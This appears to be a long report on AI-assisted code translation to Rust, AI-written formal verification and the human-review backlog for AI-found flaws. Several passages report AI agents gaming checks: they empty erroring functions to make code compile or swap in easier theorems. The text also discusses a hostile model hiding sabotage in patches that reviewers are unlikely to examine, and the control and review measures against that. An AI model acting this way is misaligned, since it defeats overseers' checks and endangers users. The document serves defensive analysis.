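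AI can write many of the missing tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries, aiming to cover every branch, meaning each direction the code can take at a decision. The tests covered 88% of branches on average and cost about $13 per library. They were as effective as the experts' tests at guiding translation. But the libraries had at most 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius say that much larger programs would require a reliable way to divide up the work. Another TRACTOR team, described in Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, is building a tool meant to prove mathematically that two programs behave the same way.

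### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator gives a detailed account in Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. Jarred Sumner was tired of fixing the resulting crashes one by one, and in May 2026 had an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 translate the whole program. (Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so this was Sumner's own employer's model.)

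Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. Two more copies reviewed each change solely to find reasons it was wrong. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that writing the code took about two days, fixing compiler errors half a day, and getting the tests to pass about five days. At one point, Sumner told agents to make the code compile, and they did so by emptying the functions that had errors, much as Intel's model had done.

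The port of Bun took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. By that estimate, the port was finished about 33 times as fast and used about a hundredth of the engineering time. The new version passed all of Bun's tests, which include over a million checks on each major operating system. The team could use the tests unchanged because they are written in TypeScript and check Bun from outside.

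The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. In another, the translation carried over an old counting error, but Rust stopped the program where the original could have written past the end of its memory.

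About 4% of the new code was inside unsafe blocks in July, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries that nobody translated. Getting the rewrite to users also took longer than writing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began using it on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner merged it into the main code. On 8 July, other users could get it only as a preview.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, took a slower route when it rewrote in Rust the software that runs its Copilot coding agents. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. Toub led the work, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in 14.5 weeks for roughly $120,000 in AI costs, and no person read all of the code. GitHub's publicity credited one engineer, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub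 Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software.

GitHub used AI to help port its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust, as InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports. The team replaced the old program piece by piece in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The main gain was speed, and the new software ran at least three times as fast in GitHub's benchmarks. The project is good evidence of how quickly AI can port software. It provides little evidence of how many security flaws a port removes, because TypeScript already manages memory for the programmer.

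### What 100 million lines would take

Bradley and Sastry propose a "Great Refactor" of the open-source libraries on which critical systems depend. It would translate 100 million lines into Rust before 2030, for $100 million. A non-profit with tens of staff would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers, translate them with AI, have security and Rust experts review the results, and help users switch. The budget comes to $1 a line, compared with $1,000 a line in an industry estimate, quoted by Wallach, of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines.

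The two finished rewrites make the price look reasonable:

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 535,000 | 800,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost per line | 31 cents | 15 cents |
| 100 million lines, one team | 5.6 years | 35 years |
| 100 million lines, 20 teams | 3.4 months | 21 months |
| AI cost of 100 million lines | $31 million | $15 million |

This calculation is misleading, because both projects had advantages that most old libraries lack. The people who ran the projects owned the software, knew it well and could decide when to release the new version. Gergely's conditions for repeating Bun's success include a motivated engineer who knows the code and an extremely strong set of tests. Bradley and Sastry look for libraries that have enough tests and hardly any maintainers, but a library that nobody has time to maintain often has poor tests too.

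The 100 million lines would also be spread over many separate projects. Suppose there are 2,000 libraries of 50,000 lines each. Translating one would take a day at Bun's pace. If one person needs three months to learn how a library works, improve its tests, review the result and help its users switch, a staff of 50 would need ten years to finish them all. Instant translation would save only about six weeks. Cutting the other work to one month per library would reduce the total to three years and four months, in time for a 2030 deadline if the work had started by the summer of 2026. The Great Refactor therefore depends much more on better testing and faster review than on faster translation. Bradley and Sastry expect human review to be the main bottleneck, and a library's maintainers may still decline to adopt the new version.

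### The case against mass translation

In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky warned against rewriting software from scratch. Old code looks messy partly because it contains years of fixes for problems that users ran into. The lessons from those problems are often not written down anywhere else, so people who throw the code away have to learn them again. Arie van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, has a similar worry about AI. A Microsoft job advertisement set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers can modernise millions of lines in months, and he fears that company boards will believe it.

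Spolsky's warning applies less to a close translation, which keeps the odd-looking bug fixes. Sumner chose this method for Bun, and says that anyone who understands the old code can understand the new. But a close translation also keeps more of the old code's memory handling, and Bun's team is still removing unsafe blocks. A freer translation can make the code both safer and tidier, as Bradley and Sastry want, but it is more likely to lose a fix whose purpose nobody remembers.

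Developers can catch many such losses by running both versions side by side. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI to move part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks, a job that would have taken months by hand. The developer required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and found no new faults in about 25,000 lines. The method suited this part of the engine well because it turns text into instructions, which are easy to compare, and because JavaScript has a large public set of tests. The comparison is much harder for software that controls a machine or whose results depend on timing.

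Someone also has to maintain the new code for years. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that C-family programmers outnumber Rust programmers a thousand to one. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may not want to learn a new language to maintain a translation that no human has read in full. AI can explain and document the code, and it now repairs much of what it writes, but the volunteer would then depend on it to judge changes to their own library. The shortage of reviewers would therefore continue after the translation was finished.

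Some old software can't move to safe Rust. Code that works directly with hardware needs unsafe blocks, and some devices can't run Rust programs or accept new software.

Defenders may not need to translate everything, however. Wallach would start with parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming files and messages. An attacker's data reaches them first, and Wallach estimates that hand-written parsers are arguably behind 80% of the publicly listed flaws in C and C++ software. Many parsers are also small, and developers can compare a translated parser's output exactly with the original's. Google has gradually moved sensitive parts of Android to Rust without a full rewrite, and the share of Android's flaws that are memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years.

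## Proving that software is correct

A program in safe Rust can still give wrong answers. Formal verification can rule those out too. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do and must never do. They then prove mathematically that the program meets it, and a computer checks the proof. This used to take experts years even for a small program. AI can now write most of the proof in weeks or days, but people still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want the program to do.

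### A small example

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny function that finds the largest number in a list could look like this:

```
method Largest(list: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |list| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |list| ==> list[i] <= best
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |list| && list[i] == best
{
  best := list[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |list|
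    invariant 1 <= k <= |list|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> list[i] <= best
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && list[i] == best
  {
    if list[k] > best { best := list[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. If the list has at least one number, the result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger than the result.

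The "invariant" lines are for the proof. They state that once the program has processed k numbers, its result is the largest of those k. Dafny checks that this is true at the start, when k is 1, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the result is the largest number in the list. The proof covers every possible list, which no set of tests can do.

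If the programmer sets the first result to 0 instead of the first number in the list, Dafny rejects the program. Tests with positive numbers would all pass, but for the list −5, −3 the function would return 0. Dafny can also reject a correct program. It would reject the correct version of this one if the invariants were left out, because it can't work out the proof without them.

An accepted program may also be wrong if the specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A function that always returns 0 meets that specification, so the checker accepts it, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

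### What verification cost before AI

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code. The project took about 25 person-years, with about 12 spent on verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest on tools and proof libraries.

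At 12 person-years for 7,500 lines, one expert verifies 625 lines a year. Verifying the 100 million lines of the proposed Great Refactor at that rate would take 160,000 person-years.

The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Some methods need less work. The Dafny language, for example, leaves much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, but programmers still have to supply invariants and other hints, and few have learned how.

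CompCert also shows what the effort can achieve. Researchers spent about six CPU-years testing it with a tool that looks for compiler errors. The seL4 project quotes their finding that CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which the tool found no wrongly translated code.

### Why proof writing suits AI

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes proof writing as one of the best uses for language models, because their mistakes do little harm there. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. A confident explanation doesn't change the checker's result, though it might persuade a tired human reviewer.

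The checker is also fast. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which writes proofs in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics. Once Lean has loaded its libraries, it checks a piece of a proof in about 0.2 seconds. An EasyProver agent can give subproblems or alternative approaches to other agents, with up to 64 working at once. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents in total. The search ends when one complete proof passes the check.

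Extra attempts are therefore much more useful here than in patching, where somebody has to work out which draft patches are good. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker can identify it.

Agents can still cheat by replacing the theorem with an easier one, marking a gap so that Lean accepts it for now, or adding a convenient assumption. EasyProver locks the theorem before the search starts, and its final check rejects proofs with gaps or unapproved assumptions.

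The checker can also have flaws. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on errors in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such errors. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several independent programs. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision from a human expert. An AI trying to pass off a false proof would have to get it past all of them.

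### Benchmark results in Lean, Verus and Dafny

In Lean, AI went from failing most program-verification tasks to solving nearly all of the established ones in little more than a year. Ganguly and colleagues used a standard version of Claude Fable 5 with no extra training, and compared their results from October 2026 with the best earlier ones:

| Lean benchmark | Tasks | Earlier result | EasyProver |
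|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | 100% (2026) | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% (2026) | 100% |
| NTP4VC, from industrial software | 600 | 3.0% (2026) | 99.5% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 54.0% (2026) | 79.0% of 143 |
| AEGIS | 2,000 | None | 52.7% |

The best score on Verina rose especially fast, from 4.9% when the benchmark came out in 2025 to 100% in 2026. The company Harmonic reached 96.8% later in 2025, and the company Logical Intelligence reached 100% the next year. EasyProver's scores on the four older benchmarks also count tasks where it proved the statement false, as it did in nine NTP4VC tasks.

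Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. It consists of statements about Rust programs that conventional software has translated into Lean. Proofs about these programs must handle numbers that overflow and positions outside a list, which an idealised version of the program would leave out. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved two thirds of the statements about easy problems but only 38% of those about hard ones.

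These tasks supply the statement to prove. Other tests also require the AI to write the specification, and some require the program as well, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *P³* (2026). *VeriContest* (2026) tests all three skills on 1,006 programming problems in Rust, with a proof checker called Verus. In May 2026, the best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a proof for 13.8%. It got all three right for 6.8%. In November, Vempaty and colleagues reported 7.8% for their system on the two thirds of the problems that come from LeetCode, where the best earlier result was 5.5%. Weaker models and less searching explain part of the gap between these scores and the Lean results, but writing the specification is a separate difficulty.

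Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an existing system for Dafny with Claude Opus 4.7 and tested it on simple Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" line, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right. The system did not instruct the model to write these lines, so the result shows little about the model's ability, but it does show that the share of programs a checker accepts is a poor measure of how many are correct.

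### Real programs verified with AI

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) offer the closest comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, with Claude writing the proofs.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
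| Work | 12 person-years, or 25 with tools and design | Two researchers, 102 days |

If both researchers worked throughout, they spent about 0.56 person-years, between a twentieth and a fortieth of the labour that went into seL4. Not all of the difference is due to AI, because the researchers could build on years of later research, including a ready-made mathematical model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to develop many of its own methods. On the other hand, nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify, and the proof includes the start-up and assembly code that the seL4 proof left out. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

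Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers much more code. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. The proofs show that the compiled libraries will not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in the XML-reading library libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. Earlier automated testing of all these libraries had missed the bugs.

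Another project produced a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. De Moura told an audience in March 2026 that "this was not expected to be possible yet" (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project took the Lean developer Kim Morrison and Claude about two months and 660 sessions. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte returns the original data.

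### How a theorem differs from a program

AI's results in mathematics suggest that difficult proofs are no longer the main obstacle. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, September 2026) reported that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By mid-November, the company Axiom had a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. OpenAI had also published Lean code with about 290 theorems (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Some of that code proves new results, including a step towards a conjecture from 1960.

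Proving a new theorem may require an idea that nobody has had before. Proving a program correct usually doesn't, but the proof has to cover a huge number of small details. The bigger difference is in the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, never changes, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A program often has no exact statement of what it should do, its owners change it every few weeks, and it has to run on a physical machine.

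Formal statements can be wrong in mathematics too. Xena shows a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the right one. About 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files don't contain the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI never said that they did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof passed Lean" could assume so.

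### Writing the specification

Some properties can be specified once for many programs. For example, no library should crash, whatever its purpose. Anthropic turned the libraries' existing automated tests into specifications of this kind, so each library took little human time. But proving that a library never crashes does not prove that it works correctly, because a library that rejected every file would also never crash.

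Morrison's theorem about compression, taken alone, would also hold for a program that left all data unchanged. A published standard or an older program can supply a more demanding specification. For example, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the official description of the format. Such sources make the work much faster, but someone still has to choose what to take from them.

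If no such source exists, people have to decide what they want. Even for the function that finds the largest number in a list, someone has to decide what should happen if the list is empty. For a hospital's dosing software, a doctor or pharmacist has to make such choices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed much of the structure and many of the specifications for xv6 themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They didn't need to read the 1.6 million lines of proof.

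AI can draft specifications, but the drafts need checking. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to have a proof that refers to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that don't match the task.

Computers can do part of this checking too. Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing whether a specification rejects answers known to be wrong. Random tests showed that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026). These tests find gaps, but they can't determine what the program's users want.

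Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions because proofs now take less work. Suppose a team spent three months specifying a library, 20 proving it correct and one confirming that the specification was right. Instant proofs would cut the total from 24 months to four. If AI drafts also cut the time to write the specification from three months to one, the total would fall to two months, half of it spent confirming the specification. AI can shorten specification work considerably, but it saves the least time on programs with unusual purposes and no written requirements.

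Even an imperfect specification can help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model write a formal description of one of the company's programs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes, although nobody had shown that the finished program was correct.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers only the code and behaviour that its authors included. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of zlib after Morrison's team had verified it. A fuzzer ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to make an unverified part of the program stop working, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs.

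Verified code still performs well when tested with altered inputs. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified component for Linux that checks proofs about small programs before they run inside the kernel. Its developers fed 64 million altered inputs to Keel and to an unverified program that does the same job. Keel never crashed, while the other program had five bugs. They ran the tests because their proof assumes that the compiler and memory work as expected.

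Engineers can remove the compiler from this list by proving properties of the compiled program, as Anthropic and the xv6 researchers did. They also no longer need an exact mathematical description of the programming language, which Rust lacked when *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* appeared. But they do need an accurate model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of RISC-V, the processor design they used.

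Anthropic's proofs also concern RISC-V versions of the libraries, but most servers run x86 versions, so an x86 compiler error could still create a flaw. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) reports a proof for a complete x86 Linux program, so this gap may close. Other gaps are harder to close. Anthropic's proofs don't cover faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once or when the hardware malfunctions, and the xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't spy on another.

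### When the code changes

A change to the code can invalidate its proof. Many changes to seL4 are easy to accommodate, but a change to a central part can require a lot of new proof. Its developers often try new features without verification and verify only those worth keeping. Proofs about compiled code are especially fragile because even a new version of the compiler can change the instructions.

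AI makes revising a proof much less of a problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved all 1.6 million lines of their proof to Lean after finishing it. Developers could have agents repair the proof after every change and hold back the release until the proof passes. In an emergency, they may still have to release a patch before its proof is ready.

Large proofs also take a lot of computing power to check. According to the Xena post, an attempt to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that Lean's additional kernels can't yet handle the largest proofs.

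### Can proof replace code review?

Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. This makes sense for any property the specification covers. If a checker has confirmed that a loop can't write past the end of a list, nobody needs to read the loop to check for that error. Proofs also help defenders who don't trust their own AI, because a valid proof is equally good whoever wrote it.

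But people still have to review the specification and the assumptions. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule out a hidden feature that sends passwords to a stranger. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles also points out that no mathematical formula defines a good user interface, so people will have to judge such parts of a program by using them.

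This saves more reviewing time when the specification is much shorter than the code. The function for the largest number has two "ensures" lines, which anyone who knows the notation can check in a minute. A business program full of exceptions may need a specification nearly as long as the program. Proof is therefore most useful for small components with a clear purpose, such as parsers, compression and encryption. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and planning from the start how users will adopt the verified versions. For larger systems, it recommends looking for other measures that can work sooner.

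## Human review and sign-off

Most software has no proof that a computer could check, so a person usually decides whether a reported flaw is real and whether a patch is good enough to release. AI now finds flaws so fast that these decisions have become the bottleneck. One public dataset shows the resulting backlog in open-source software.

### The queue on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629 of the flaws.

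Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step". No one had yet reviewed or reported about 28,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic and the firms also lacked the capacity to report every confirmed flaw, so some reports were delayed.

Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. This gets reports out sooner, but the maintainers have to weed out the false ones themselves. If the direct reports are as accurate as the candidates the firms reviewed, nearly 190 of them are false.

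The change since 22 May, 164 days earlier, shows how fast the queue is growing:

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |

At about three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 open reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. If reports keep arriving at the same rate, the backlog will pass 11,000 within a year. Maintainers would have to patch six or seven times as fast to stop it growing.

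Finding more flaws hasn't led to more patches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidate flaws and 421 patches almost five months after Project Glasswing began. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Over the next two months or so, Claude found almost 12,000 more candidates, while maintainers kept patching about three flaws a day.

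Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports by November, so they had already responded to at least 3,006 of the unpatched flaws, or about two thirds.

### How reliable the count is

Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, and maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice. But even if maintainers had patched twice as many flaws by each date as Anthropic knew of, they would need more than a year and a half to patch the rest.

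Many of the reports are also recent, with over two thirds sent after 22 May. Maintainers normally get some time to repair a flaw before its details become public. If repairs routinely took three months, about 1,900 reports would be open at any moment even if no one had fallen behind. That would leave about 2,500 open reports unexplained.

Some confirmed flaws matter little, since the firms count a flaw as confirmed even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. If half of the open reports are serious and maintainers deal with those first, the serious ones alone will take almost two years to deal with.

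Garrity also found that Anthropic's numbers were inconsistent. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings, marked only 202 as fixed. It marked 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the high confirmation rate. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. If the ledger's count of patches is correct, the backlog is longer than the dashboard suggests.

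The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", noted that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this objection. It contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that the published details match. They still can't check the 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed. The low number of patches is easier to explain, because maintainers elsewhere describe the same overload.

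### What reviewers deal with at curl and Linux

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes two surges of AI-written reports to the project. The first was mostly nonsense, including a report of a dangerous function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. To discourage such reports, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, on 1 February 2026. Reports soon returned in large numbers, but most were now good.

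Technically correct reports take longer to deal with than false ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a flaw in a function that doesn't exist, but if the error is real, the maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could use it or whether it is an ordinary bug. AI tools still judge this poorly. Stenberg says the assessment takes hours to days per report, while the fix is usually quick, so faster patch writing saves curl little time. Several people also often run the same tools and report the same flaw.

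Mythos Preview reported five security flaws in curl. Garrity recounts that the curl team confirmed one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three. Five reports are too few to cast doubt on a 94.2% confirmation rate across hundreds of projects. Curl is also among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it has fewer real flaws left to find, and a larger share of a model's reports are false alarms.

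Stenberg also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, almost a year's work for one person. The review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

Linux has had a similar year. In April, its creator Linus Torvalds guessed that AI tools would keep finding obscure faults for some time, and said this might be the "new normal" (Torvalds, *Linux 7.0*, 2026). He soon described the project's security mailing list as "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools, often on the same day, and the security team spent its time forwarding messages or replying that someone had fixed the problem weeks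 ago. By August, the fixes had made the releases unusually large. AI tools found many of the faults, but people still wrote the patches, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026).

The first sign of improvement came in November, when Torvalds announced that AI had driven many of the latest fixes and that he would stop mentioning this because people could take it for granted. The maintainer of BPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point but might be starting to move toward it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) notes that he didn't say which patches came from AI or suggest that they skipped the usual review.

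That same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviews changes to Linux's memory management, announced that he would stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. He told The Register that AI-generated submissions had gone from one a week to one a day to half of what he saw (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). "The amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much," he said (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*).

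Both accounts can be true, because Torvalds was comparing bug reports with fixes, whereas Stoakes was counting all the patches that somebody has to read, including ones that add features. An AI-written fix shortens the list of known bugs, but it first has to wait for review. BPF shows that a well-staffed team can get ahead of its bug reports with AI help. If reviewers in other areas give up, fewer people will be left there to do the same.

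### Cotra's dilemma

AI companies have more reason than most to let AI work unchecked, but they still don't for most of their code. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, the news site Decrypt reported. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is taking over parts of AI research while humans remain involved.

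The 88% is the share of changes that involved any human work, whether an engineer gave one sentence of guidance or wrote half the code. Only about one change in eight went through without human work, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that work is left.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If people still read every line with the same care, review would take eight times as long.

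Ajeya Cotra sees this as a central problem for AI safety. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI for their safety work. They will therefore have to choose between checking its work slowly and taking the risk of trusting it. She thinks the crucial step is to combine several methods until people have good reason to rely on the output. These include control techniques, which limit the damage a model can do even if it is hostile; alignment techniques, which aim to give it the right goals; and interpretability, the study of what happens inside it.

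In the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by 1Password, between 42% and 74% of AI-written patches were wrong in some way. If an AI system patched all 4,458 open flaws on Anthropic's dashboard at those error rates and nobody checked the results, maintainers would release roughly 1,900 to 3,300 bad patches. Today's best systems may well do better, especially on simple flaws, but a project can't know that without checking.

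Sabotage is a bigger worry than honest mistakes. A model with hostile aims could hide a new flaw in a patch, and a single flaw in a widely used library could expose millions of machines. The model could also put the flaw in the patch that reviewers were least likely to examine. A method that catches most mistakes may therefore do little against sabotage.

### Ways to need less human review

Linux has introduced an AI review bot called Sashiko, and Meta provides access to its models, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Developers run several leading models on each patch so that one model can catch another's false reports. Posch also reports that Linux contributors no longer have to label AI-assisted patches, while most open-source projects have banned or restricted AI contributions.

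AI reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. If 58 of 100 draft patches are correct, an AI reviewer that accepts 95% of correct patches and rejects 80% of wrong ones would pass 55 correct patches and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the accepted patches would be correct. A second, equally accurate reviewer with independent errors would raise this to 97%, but one that made exactly the same mistakes would change nothing. A second reviewer also wouldn't help against sabotage if both models had the same hostile aims, so projects should use models from different developers, including older models that they have more reason to trust.

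People could also check only a sample. At Zhang and colleagues' 44 minutes per patch, checking 300 randomly chosen patches out of 4,458 would take 220 hours instead of about 3,270. If a tenth of all the patches were faulty, the faulty share of the sample would usually be within three or four percentage points of that. If the model had sabotaged one patch in every hundred, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had sabotaged only one patch, the chance would be about 7%. Sampling is reasonable for a small utility, but people should still read every change to a library that protects passwords or bank transfers.

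For some flaws, a proof can replace much of the reviewers' reading. About two thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, which a proof could rule out. But wolfSSL's certificate flaw was a failure to reject forgeries, and before a proof could rule that out, someone would have to specify exactly which certificates the program should accept.

Paying maintainers might help more than any of these, because the backlog is less work than it looks. If each open report took a full working day, all 4,458 would take about 20 person-years, or $4 million at $200,000 a year per engineer. The average project has only six or seven open reports from Anthropic. These reports wait so long because many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs who also receive reports from other people. Stenberg lists about 30 affected projects, from Firefox to Wireshark, and describes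 their maintainers as understaffed, underfunded and overworked.

Companies that pay their engineers and control their own code release fixes much faster. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, according to the Register report that Slashdot quotes. The September total was higher than the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers a year of findings. The flaws aren't directly comparable, and Microsoft is far bigger than any volunteer project, but the contrast suggests that careful review doesn't have to take years.

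New staff can't review well straight away, though, because they first have to learn why the code works as it does. The existing maintainers have to teach them while the reports keep coming. Maintainers also need to trust newcomers before giving them the right to approve changes, since an attacker could apply for the job.

A project can also approve routine fixes in advance. Linux already does something close to this with Coccinelle, a tool that applies the same edit wherever a pattern occurs in the code. Linuxiac reports that automated Coccinelle updates made up much of the largest first release candidate in Linux's history. Reviewers can concentrate on the rule behind such an edit instead of working out each change from scratch.

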